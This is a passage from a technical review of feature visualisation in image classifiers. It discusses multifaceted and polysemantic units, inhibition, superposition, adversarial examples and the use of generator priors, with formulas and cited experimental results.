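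Repetition also occurs in images made for class units, which have a single output and no positions to average over. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues consider two explanations for the scattered pieces of pepper in images made for the class "bell pepper". The network may have learned only local details, such as shiny green skin, and not the shape of a whole pepper. Or the search method may cause the scattering, because it changes pixels individually and can raise the activation more easily by adding details than by arranging them.

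*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, supports the second explanation. It points out that each step for a class such as "ostrich" both intensifies the ostriches already in the image and starts to draw new pieces of ostrich, and that the gradient does not separate the two effects. To avoid this, the researchers first smooth the image heavily, which leaves one blurred object near the centre, and then sharpen it while changing the centre more than the edges. This produced far fewer duplicates. But the procedure tends to produce a single central object for every class, so a single central ostrich in the result is no evidence that the network responds more strongly to one ostrich than to several.

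### Facets and the diversity term

A search usually produces one picture, which may show only one of a unit's facets. In *Feature Visualization*, the ordinary optimised picture for unit 143 of mixed4a contains two eyes and edges that curve only downwards, so it looks like the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then made several pictures at once, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. They concluded that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs that excite the unit broadly supported this conclusion, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

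The extra term, called a diversity term, compares the pictures by their texture. For each picture, the program computes a Gram matrix G from the activations in one layer:

G_ij = Σ_p f_i(p) f_j(p)

Here f_i(p) is the activation of channel i at position p. The entry G_ij is large if channels i and j tend to be active in the same places, wherever in the image those places are. Two pictures of fur therefore have similar matrices even if the fur is in different corners. The diversity term is the negative of the similarity between matrices, added up over all pairs of pictures a and b:

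D = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the division removes the effect of overall strength. The search then maximises the activations and D together.

The method produced four different curvy patterns for unit 97 of mixed4a, several types of ball for unit 9 of mixed5a, and cats, foxes and cars for unit 55 of mixed4e. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took this last mixture as a sign that single units may not be the right elements for explaining a network. In their later work on circuits, Olah and colleagues argued that unit 55 does not respond to something that cats and cars share, because its pictures contain specific details such as whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

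According to *Feature Visualization*, the diversity term can add unrelated things, such as eyes, to a picture, and can make the pictures differ in unnatural ways. For the ball unit, one might want a football in one picture and a golf ball in another, but the term rewards any difference in texture, whether or not it corresponds to a kind of ball. Nguyen and colleagues write in their 2019 survey that nobody knows how different the pictures should be, or which measure of difference to use.

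Because of these side effects, the absence of a feature is more informative than its presence. If a picture without eyes strongly activates unit 143, eyes are not necessary for strong activation. But eyes in one picture from a diverse set may be there only to make that picture different from the others.

### Starting from clusters of photographs

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* finds the facets in photographs and leaves the objective unchanged. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suspected that ordinary searches produce mixtures because nothing specifies which facet to draw, so different areas of the image develop into fragments of different facets. They worked with a version of AlexNet and used the following procedure for each class:

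1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations in a late layer.
2. Compress each list of activations to 50 numbers, and then to a point on a two-dimensional map where similar photographs lie close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
5. Start one search from each average image.

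For a hidden unit, they replaced the class's photographs with the 1,000 that excited the unit most, out of 50,000.

The pictures for "bell pepper" separated into a single red pepper on white, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant or on a cutting board. For "grocery store", the facets included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the front of the shop seen from the car park. The network assigned some of the produce pictures a higher probability for "custard apple" or "fig" than for "grocery store", even though the search had maximised the grocery-store unit. Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets became more varied, differing at first in rotation and colour and, in later layers, in the number and type of objects.

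To test what happens between facets, the researchers also blended two photographs from different clusters of one class in various proportions and started a search from each blend. The search usually ended in one facet or the other and seldom in a hybrid. This need not conflict with the additive account, which predicts that mixtures score well, because the two photographs in a blend occupy the same pixels, whereas an ordinary mixture places its parts in different regions. Gradient ascent also finds only peaks near its starting point, so the result doesn't show which image has the highest activation.

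It is hard to tell how much of the coherence comes from the network and how much from the starting image. An average of 15 photographs already has a colour scheme and a rough layout, so a blue background in the final picture is weak evidence that the unit responds to blue. But the search often produced objects that did not follow the outline left in the average, and the cheeseburger and the milk can came out smaller than their outlines. Nguyen and colleagues took the coherent pictures as evidence that classifiers learn the overall structure of objects as well as local details, but said they could not establish from their observations why the method works.

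Failed searches are also hard to interpret. Searches that started from photographs of stuffed peppers produced images of whole peppers. The network may have learned nothing about stuffing, or whole peppers may be so common that most starting points lead to them. The researcher also has to choose the number of clusters, and no cluster can represent a facet that is missing from the photographs.

### Similar pictures from different kinds of unit

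An optimised picture that contains several parts can come from three kinds of unit. A multifaceted unit responds to varied examples of one concept, such as different types of ball. A polysemantic unit responds separately to unrelated things, as unit 55 does to cats and cars. A conjunctive unit responds only when the parts occur together, such as a dog with a leash.

The additive formula shows why the picture cannot separate a conjunctive unit from the others. Take two units that both add up parts A and B with weights of 1 and differ only in the constant b:

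| Image contains | Activation if b = −0.5 | Activation if b = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| B alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The unit with b = −0.5 responds to either part alone, while the unit with b = −1.5 responds only when both are present. Changing b shifts the sum by the same amount for every image, so the same image maximises both units.

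Testing each part alone and then both together can distinguish a unit that responds to either part from a conjunctive unit. The responses to the separate parts are decisive, because even the unit that responds to either part reacts three times as strongly to both, so a strong response to the combination proves little. Each part also has to be at full strength in each test, since a conjunctive unit may respond to one part if that part is strong enough. Unit 55 responds to ordinary photographs of cats without cars and of cars without cats, which already provides much of the answer for that unit.

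It is difficult in practice to change one part of an image and leave the rest alone. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues automated such experiments in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). Their system, MAIA, uses a vision-language model to generate and edit test images. For example, it can compare a unit's responses to a bow tie on a pet and on a child, or add antelope horns to a horse. To check MAIA's conclusions, the group built 85 artificial units with known behaviour. Some detect a single concept, some detect either of two concepts, such as trains or musical instruments, and some detect one concept only when another is present.

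Human judges compared MAIA's descriptions of these units with those of MILAN, an older system that uses only the photographs that activate a unit most. They preferred MAIA's in 73% of comparisons. When the comparison was with human experts who used the same tools, they preferred MAIA's in 53%. MAIA became less accurate when it could use only photographs or only generated images, so the two sources seem to complement each other. Its image editor sometimes failed to remove an object, so the group had MAIA prompt it to replace objects instead, for example by putting a plain shirt in place of a bow tie.

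*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) studied ten units, chosen from a late stage of ResNet-50, whose most activating patches of real photographs fell into distinct clusters. Gupta and Kumar replaced the most activating patch in an image with another patch. Activation rose when the new patch came from the same cluster and fell when it came from a different one. They took this as proof that the clusters are real causes of activation. But a unit that responds separately to both kinds of patch should still respond after the exchange, so the drop might instead mean that the surrounding image matters. Showing each patch on a plain background would help distinguish these explanations.

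Multifaceted and polysemantic units both respond to each part alone, so neither the separate parts nor the combination can distinguish them. They differ in whether the parts have a common subject, which depends partly on the level of description. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the categories are broad ("mammals") and two if they are species. Nguyen and colleagues met the same problem with a unit whose image seemed to combine a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks, so "something underwater" might be a single concept covering them all. Two further methods, which trace an activation back to the pixels responsible, did not settle whether the unit had one meaning or several.

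Connections to earlier layers provide some further evidence. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) took the 100 images that activated a unit in ResNet-50 most strongly and grouped them by how much each unit in the layer below had contributed to the response. One unit's images split into lipsticks and boars, each group with its own set of contributing units. But separate pathways do not prove that two meanings are unrelated. In Inception V1, left-facing and right-facing dog heads also activate the same unit through separate pathways, though they are plainly facets of one concept.

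### Tense images and hidden inhibition

A part can also matter by lowering a unit's activation, which a picture of the strongest excitation doesn't show. Hamblin and colleagues give the example of a banana detector that must not respond to ducks' bills. Suppose one unit responds to yellow curved shapes with a weight of 1, and a second unit does the same but also has a weight of −1 from ducks' eyes. The best image for either unit is a yellow curve with no eye, because an eye does nothing for the first unit and lowers the second's activation. But a photograph of a duck gives 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second. The optimised pictures don't show this difference, which makes only the second unit useful for detecting bananas.

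A negative weight changes a unit's output only when there is also some excitation for it to cancel, so searching for the image that inhibits the unit most does not show the weight's effect. If the weight is on an eye feature, the search might produce an image of nothing but eyes. That image makes the sum very negative, but ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, and the output would have been zero without the weight too.

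Hamblin and colleagues therefore study maximally tense images, which strongly excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. They multiply each activation in an earlier layer by its gradient, as in their test of additivity, but total the positive and negative products separately:

a ≈ E⁺ − E⁻

E⁺ is the total excitation and E⁻ the total inhibition. The sum on the left is the unit's value before ReLU. A blank patch of colour and a tense image can both give a value near zero, but E⁺ and E⁻ are small for the patch and large for the tense image.

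They applied this to unit 379 of mixed3b, one of the curve detectors in Inception V1. Its most exciting images contain curves at one orientation, and its most inhibiting images contain curves at the opposite one. Some of its tense images contain an exciting curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another. In others, the same spot both excites and inhibits the unit through different channels. To see which features were responsible for each effect, they ran two searches from a tense image, one exaggerating the features that excite the unit and the other exaggerating those that inhibit it.

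They also tested whether people can guess what inhibits a feature from what excites it. Participants saw six exciting images and tried to pick the most inhibiting image out of nine. They succeeded for the first layer, where the inhibiting image is roughly the exciting one with its colours reversed, but not for later layers. For those later layers, showing only the exciting images leaves out information that viewers cannot guess.

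Cancellation can also hide what happens after a unit responds. Liu and colleagues examined a unit in a small network for handwritten digits that was highly active on images of the digit 3 but had little net effect on the score for "3". They calculated the contribution of each of the 16,384 paths from this unit through the next two layers to the score. The positive and negative contributions were about as large as those for "8" and "9", whose scores the unit changed considerably, but for "3" they almost cancelled out.

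Tense images, in which excitation and inhibition cancel, are harder to interpret in deep layers because overlap between feature directions can also produce this cancellation. Hamblin and colleagues compared 20 units in each layer of Inception V1. The images that excited the units most were almost all different, but in deeper layers many units had the same tense images. This is what one would expect if the tension came from overlap rather than from anything specific to each unit.

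## Interference between features and patterns people cannot see

Besides recognisable parts in impossible combinations, the images that most excite a unit often contain patterns that people can't recognise as anything. These patterns have two main explanations. They may be side effects of packing many features into few dimensions, in which case they matter little when the network processes a photograph. Or they may be real properties of photographs that people can't see and that the network uses all the time. Most of the evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are made by a similar search that starts from a photograph.

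### How small overlaps add up

Suppose each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and a strength aᵢ, and the activity h of a layer is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its strength. To read off feature j, a later unit takes the dot product of this activity with vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own activation. The second is interference, the sum of the other features' activations, each weighted by its overlap with feature j. If every other feature's direction were perpendicular to vⱼ, the overlaps would be zero and the unit's value would be exactly aⱼ.

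Suppose the overlaps are all 0.1 in size, some positive and some negative. If a photograph contains three unrelated features at full strength, each shifts the reading up or down by 0.1, and the total shift is typically √3 × 0.1, or about 0.17. Now suppose 100 features are active at a strength of only 0.1, all with positive overlaps. Each adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so together they add 1.0, as much as feature j at full strength. If the signs of the overlaps were random, the same 100 features would typically shift the reading by only 0.1.

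Networks can suppress ordinary interference by adding a negative constant. If the unit subtracts 0.2 and then replaces negative results with zero, the disturbance of 0.17 disappears, but the coordinated disturbance of 1.0 is only reduced to 0.8.

Activation maximisation finds such coordinated combinations automatically, because the gradient for each feature is proportional to its overlap with j. If the squares of the strengths must again total 1, the best mixture for 100 overlaps of 0.1 has feature j at 0.71 and each of the others at 0.07. The activation is 1.41, and half of it comes from features that are unrelated to j and individually too faint to notice. This assumes the search can raise each feature separately, which may not be possible by changing pixels.

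The image alone can't show whether a feature contributes through a useful connection, as wheels do for a car detector, or through an accidental overlap. The difference may also be missing from the activity that later layers receive. If the 100 other directions in this example are perpendicular to one another, activating them all at 0.1 produces exactly the same activity in the layer as activating feature j alone.

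Training seems to keep interference low on ordinary inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent twenty features in ten dimensions. The features were split into two groups of ten, and features in the same group always occurred together. The network made the directions within each group nearly perpendicular, so most of the overlap was between groups. They suggest that an image classifier might have one such group for animals (fur, ears, eyes) and another for buildings (corners, windows, doors). If so, the directions for fur and windows could overlap with little interference on ordinary photographs, because few are full of both, but an optimised image can be.

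### Evidence from small networks

Elhage and colleagues were also the first to connect this interference with adversarial examples. They varied how rarely features occurred, which changes how many features a small network packs into each dimension, and then altered the inputs by up to 10% of their average magnitude. Vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Even unlimited training data may not help, because sharing dimensions may still be the best solution when features are rare. But Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition matters in practice, and noted that adversarial examples have good explanations that don't involve it.

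Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them, and again found that vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features came in pairs with opposite directions. Adversarial training, in which the network also trains on inputs altered to cause errors, reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in an ordinary network as in an adversarially trained one, and attacks on the ordinary network activated many overlapping features at once.

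Nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features out of many, on several copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. Each copy had been trained against attacks of a different strength. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust copies more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last stage of the classifier, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 for an attack with many gradient steps, but only to 128 for a single-step attack.

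The reconstruction result could also arise because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine patterns, which would leave fewer features to reconstruct whether or not their directions overlapped. Shi and colleagues also consider the measure too indirect to establish the link with interference. The number of active features is uncertain too, because autoencoders trained on ordinary images may represent adversarial ones poorly.

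*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training increases the number of features a network represents when the network has plenty of capacity for a simple task, and reduces it when the network is short of capacity.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

If interference causes adversarial examples, the overlaps between features should predict which changes to an input will fool the network. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this first on an artificial task. Each input contains some evidence for each of several classes. The correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so the researchers could recompute it after every attack and be sure that the network was wrong. The network passes the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, which forces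 the class directions to overlap.

The most efficient change δ for moving an input from class j towards class k is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where W is the matrix that maps the input to the narrow layer, Wᵀ is its transpose, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The formula changes the evidence for a third class in proportion to how far that class's direction overlaps with wₖ − wⱼ, even if the class has nothing to do with either of the other two.

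Attacks found by gradient ascent matched the predicted direction with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and random directions scored about 0. Much of this agreement is expected, because the main network has no nonlinear steps and its gradient should point roughly in the predicted direction. In a more informative control experiment, the layer had one dimension per class. The network then made the class directions perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

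The overlaps also explained when an attack on one network fools another. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points and varied how strongly the inputs were correlated:

| Correlation between inputs | Arrangement of features | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Varies between networks | 5% |
| In pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Across all classes | Nearly the same in every network | 98% |

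Two networks whose features have the same arrangement, apart from a rotation, also have the same best attack, because rotation doesn't change the overlaps between features. Agreement between networks is therefore not a reliable sign that a pattern is a real property of images, since two networks can have the same interference because they learned from similar data.

The group then trained vision transformers on small photographs, with a narrow layer before the class scores. One attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". For each attack, the researchers compared its effects on all the classes other than the original and the target with the effects that the overlaps predicted. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

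| Dimensions for 10 classes | Average overlap | Correlation with prediction | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Overlaps predict the side effects of attacks well when the layer is narrow and poorly when it is wide. Strengthening weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can also improve the prediction without a deliberately narrow layer. When the researchers did this, the network used fewer dimensions, and the correlation between overlaps and side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

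However, accuracy under attack hardly changes as the overlap falls to a fifth of its original size. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that low capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images did rise with normal accuracy. But it also means that interference in the last layer probably isn't what makes the widest network so easy to fool. The cause might be interference in earlier layers, which this comparison did not measure, or something else. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and expect that other weaknesses may matter more in networks with spare capacity.

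### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial changes alter patterns that help to classify photographs. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over images x. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst small change to every image, and non-robust if it doesn't.

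A small example shows why a classifier would rely on a non-robust feature. Suppose a visible feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1, while a fine pattern averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.0025. The fine pattern separates the classes better because its averages are two standard deviations from the midpoint, compared with one for the visible feature. If the two vary independently, the best classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance, which gives the visible feature a weight of 1 and the fine pattern a weight of 40. A change of 0.2 reverses the evidence from the fine pattern but barely affects the visible feature. A step of gradient ascent also changes the fine pattern 40 times as much as the visible feature, so almost all of the change it makes to the input is in a pattern that people may not see.

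To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from adversarial examples:

1. Take a training photograph, such as a cat, and choose a different class, such as "deer".
2. Alter the photograph slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a deer.
3. Label the altered photograph "deer", although people still see a cat.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

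They did this in two ways. In one version they chose the new class at random, so the visible content was almost useless for predicting the label. In the other, the new class always depended on the old one, so that every cat became a deer, for example. A network that learned from the visible content would then call real cats deer and do worse than guessing. The table shows the accuracy on ordinary photographs, for CIFAR-10 and for a part of ImageNet sorted into nine broad groups:

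| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the small alterations must contain information that also occurs in ordinary photographs of the new class. The alterations might contain a little visible evidence of the new class, which could explain a small part of the accuracy in the random version. It can't easily explain the accuracy in the fixed version, where the visible content points to the wrong answer.

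Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They also repeated a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who had built adversarial examples that fool one network but not copies trained from different random starting points. Training on these gave only 11.3% and 7.8%, about as good as guessing. So some adversarial examples seem to be accidents of one network and contain no useful information.

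The accidents were common only in weak attacks. Crawford and colleagues measured how much each successful attack changed the output of four retrained copies, relative to the usual difference between photographs of the two classes. When attacks could change each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range, 64% of the successful ones changed the copies' output by less than a tenth of that difference. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. Activation maximisation usually changes an image by far more than 8/255, so if the trend continues, most of the patterns it produces should excite other networks too.

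The random shifts and rotations used in feature visualisation may also remove such accidents. When the group applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to ordinary adversarial images, 95% kept the class the attacker had chosen, but 86% of the images designed to fool only one network went back to their original class. The transformations therefore probably remove quirks of a single network more easily than patterns that several networks share.

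Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that the patterns are useful only for the task that produced them. They made one set of CIFAR-10 images that kept only non-robust features and another that kept only robust ones. They used each set for contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. Networks trained on the non-robust set reached 43% of the accuracy achieved with ordinary photographs, and those trained on the robust set reached 79%. They therefore call the non-robust patterns shortcuts. Shortcuts are less interesting as a description of the world, but a classifier trained with labels may still depend on them.

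### Why adversarially trained networks give clearer pictures

If ordinary networks respond to invisible patterns, researchers can change the network instead of restricting the search. Adversarial training chooses the weights θ that minimise the error after the worst small change to each training image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

Here L measures the error for image x with correct label y, E is the average over the training images, and ε limits the size of the change.

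In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks with and without adversarial training, then ran activation maximisation with no regulariser on units in the layer before the class scores. For the ordinary network, the result usually looked meaningless or much like the starting image. For the adversarially trained network, the search produced recognisable features, and each unit gave the same kind of feature whether the search started from noise or from various photographs. Each unit's feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated it most. When the search started from a photograph and stopped early, it added stripes or red limbs to an otherwise intact picture.

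The example with two features suggests a reason. Ilyas and colleagues studied a similar mathematical model and proved that adversarial training makes the classifier behave roughly as if every direction had extra variance. If we add 1 to both variances in the example, the weight of the visible feature falls from 1 to 0.5, and the weight of the fine pattern falls from 40 to about 0.1. Gradient ascent then changes the visible feature five times as much as the fine pattern, and the search has to make a visible change because an invisible one has little effect.

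Interference could explain the same result. An attacker who activates many overlapping features causes large errors, so adversarial training should favour networks with less overlap, whose units should be easier to interpret. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two explanations. In its experiments, the features that networks dropped during adversarial training had higher average interference than those they kept. Clearer pictures therefore don't support one explanation over the other.

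Engstrom and colleagues rightly point out that their pictures need no outside model of what images look like, so everything in them comes from the network. But adversarial training has changed that network's weights, and it no longer relies on some of the evidence that the ordinary network uses. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Crawford and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 94.1% to 87.8% and raised accuracy under a moderate attack from 3.7% to 83.2%.

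There is also no reason to expect a given unit to have the same role in both networks. A clear picture of stripes from the robust network doesn't mean that the unit in the same place in the ordinary network detects stripes beneath the noise. In the layer that Engstrom's group studied, constrained searches on ordinary networks failed to show consistent, recognisable concepts.

### Testing the two explanations on photographs

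If the odd patterns in an optimised image come from interference, they show little about ordinary computation. Photographs activate relatively few features at once, and features that often occur together overlap little, so the interference is usually small. A researcher could then reasonably use regularisers to remove the patterns. Ilyas and colleagues argue instead that the patterns occur in photographs and routinely affect the network's decisions. If so, removing them from the image hides part of what the network does, and they criticise visualisation methods that impose expectations about how images should look for this reason.

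Gorton and Lewis read the relabelling experiment differently, suggesting that training on adversarial images works because the alterations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. They don't test this, and accidental overlap alone doesn't seem to explain the result. If an attack produced "deer" through faint traces of brick and water that happened to overlap with the deer direction, a new network would learn to associate those traces with deer, which would not help it with photographs of real deer. For the training to work, the alterations must also include something that real deer have.

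But overlap may not be accidental. Stevinson and colleagues found that the directions for similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to lie closer together. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which reflects how concepts are related. If deer photographs tend to contain the features that overlap with "deer", the two accounts explain the relabelling experiment in largely the same way.

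A better test would be to take ordinary photographs that excite a unit, remove the fine patterns that the search adds for that unit, leave the visible content alone, and measure the activation again. The activation should fall if the network normally uses the patterns, but hardly change if they work only through interference in unusual combinations. The test would need a control with random changes of the same size, because any alteration to an image might affect the unit.

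*Natural Jammers* (2026) comes close to this by looking for unaltered photographs on which the patterns cause mistakes. It identifies a set of ordinary test images that adversarially trained networks classify better than standard networks do, and attributes the standard networks' mistakes to non-robust features. Patterns that mislead a network on an unaltered photograph must be part of its ordinary computation. But any two networks make some different mistakes, so the difference in accuracy alone doesn't prove that these patterns are responsible.

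Another test is to give a network more dimensions while keeping its training data the same. This should reduce interference but leave the useful patterns in the photographs. Stevinson's group partly ran this test on vision transformers, and widening one layer made almost no difference to accuracy under attack. Widening every layer would be a fairer test.

For now, the relabelling experiment is the strongest evidence that some invisible patterns belong to ordinary photographs, because it tests the network on unaltered photographs. But it concerns the classes a network outputs, not its hidden units. A unit in a middle layer could respond to a pattern that is common in photographs or to one that almost never occurs outside an optimised image, and this may differ from unit to unit.

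## Tying the image to real photographs

Blurring, random shifts and Fourier coordinates rely on general facts about images, such as that photographs contain little fine detail. Other methods add much more specific knowledge, taken directly from photographs or from a second network trained to produce realistic pictures. Their images are more coherent, but it is harder to tell what the unit contributed. If the picture for a "lawn mower" unit shows grass, the unit may respond to grass, or the second network may have learned that lawn mowers usually stand on grass.

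Researchers can partly separate the network's effect on the pictures from the effect of the added knowledge by changing one and keeping the other fixed. If they use the same added knowledge on two networks, any systematic difference between the pictures must come from the networks. When they study the same unit with different added knowledge, the difference comes from that knowledge.

### Searching through a generator

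A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) limits the search to images that a generator can produce. The generator reverses part of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. It learned to reconstruct photographs from the 4,096 activations they produce in one of CaffeNet's late layers. Its training rewarded images that matched the original's pixels, that produced similar activations in CaffeNet, and that another network could not distinguish from photographs.

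The search adjusts the code h and leaves both networks fixed:

h* = arg max [a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖]

G(h) is the image that the generator produces from the code, and the penalty keeps the code small. The group also limited each number in the code to a range typical of photographs.

Let g be the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, and let J be the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each number in the code. A step of gradient ascent with step size η changes the code by ηJᵀg, which changes the image by about ηJJᵀg. Multiplying by JJᵀ enlarges the changes that the generator makes easily. It also removes any pattern that no small change of code can produce, even if the unit would respond to that pattern very strongly. This gets rid of the noise, but it would also remove evidence of a real preference for something the generator can't produce.

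The generator also affects the layout of the picture. When Nguyen's group used generators that reversed CaffeNet's convolutional layers, the pictures filled with repeated fragments. Generators for the later layers produced whole objects, probably because each number in those layers' codes affects the entire image. The units were the same in both cases, so a picture made of fragments doesn't show that a unit responds only to fragments.

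A generator does not make everything look realistic, though. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe training CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels swapped. The pictures for its units had swapped colours too, so the colours came from the network under study. They also found that the generator could draw blurry and cut-up images. This is good evidence that the generator can show some unnatural preferences, but these changes affect the whole image, and a preference for one odd texture might be harder to show.

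The generator gave good pictures for a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of places, worse ones for GoogLeNet, and still worse ones for a 50-layer ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the generator suits networks similar to CaffeNet, or that the gradient deteriorates in deeper networks. In either case, an unclear picture doesn't mean that the deeper network learned unclear features. The generator also drew human and animal faces badly. The group chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it excited its unit.

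### Adding a model of likely codes

The generator's pictures for a unit were all much alike. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, they showed a close-up of one plant against a green background, much like the photographs that excite the unit most. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, tried to produce the variety found among ordinary photographs of the class. They treated the task as drawing samples from a distribution:

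p(x | y) ∝ p(x) p(y | x)

Here p(x) is how likely the image x is among real images, p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class y, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Applied to codes, each step is

h ← h + ε₁(R(h) − h) + ε₂ ∂log p(y | G(h))/∂h + noise

R is a network trained to remove noise from codes, so R(h) − h points from the current code towards a more ordinary one. The middle term raises the probability of the class, and the random noise keeps the search moving among different images. The three weights can be set separately. Applying the same rule to pixels instead of codes, with ε₁ and the noise set to zero, gives the unrestricted search that produces unrecognisable images.

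Adding R alone left the pictures looking much as they had before. They improved when the group trained the generator as part of R, so that R removed noise from a code by drawing an image from it and then turning that image back into a code. The cardoon pictures then varied roughly as much as randomly chosen photographs of cardoons.

We can learn little about the unit from this variety. Once the classifier's probability for the class, p(y | x), is close to 1, it can hardly rise further. After that, most changes in the picture come from the model of likely codes and the noise.

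### Strengthening what a photograph already contains

*Feature Accentuation* avoids a generator by starting from a photograph x₀ and adding a penalty for moving too far from it:

x* = arg max E[a(τ(x)) − λ‖f(τ(x)) − f(τ(x₀))‖]

The function f gives the activations in one layer of the network, and τ is a random crop with added noise. At each step, the program applies the same 16 random transformations to both images and averages the results. The search adjusts Fourier coordinates.

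The layer used for the penalty makes a large difference. If the penalty compares pixels, the search adds faint patterns all over the photograph. If it compares activations in a late layer, new objects appear across the image, because many different images give similar activations there. With an early layer, the search mostly exaggerates details already present. The weight λ must also be moderate, because a high value leaves the photograph almost unchanged and a low value lets the search redraw it.

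A viewer can compare the result with the original to see what the search added, which can help explain a network's mistakes. One network had classified a barber's shop as a truck, and the accentuated image turned the folds of a curtain into the side of a truck. The network had also classified a picture of archery as a chainsaw, apparently because the orange-tipped arrows resembled the handle and their grey shafts resembled the blade.

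The search will also add things that the network did not detect in the photograph. In one demonstration, researchers started with a photograph of an iguana and maximised the classes whose scores the photograph lowered most, including "school bus". Parts of a school bus appeared, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. Conversely, a photograph that already activates the unit as much as possible will not change, so an important region may look unimportant. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends hiding regions that contributed little to the unit's response to the original photograph. The mask must use the same scale for every photograph, because scaling each one separately would make weak contributions look strong.

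For class units, the activations from accentuated images correlated more strongly, on average, with those from the class's photographs than the photographs' activations did with each other. This is partly to be expected, because the penalty directly discourages unusual activations and an image with exaggerated class features may well be closer to the class average than a typical photograph is. In a small test, people chose which of two images excited a feature. They were right 58.4% of the time when shown accentuated images as an aid, 55.9% with top-activating photographs and 50.3% with no aid, but the standard errors were about five percentage points.

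### Matching activations instead of maximising them

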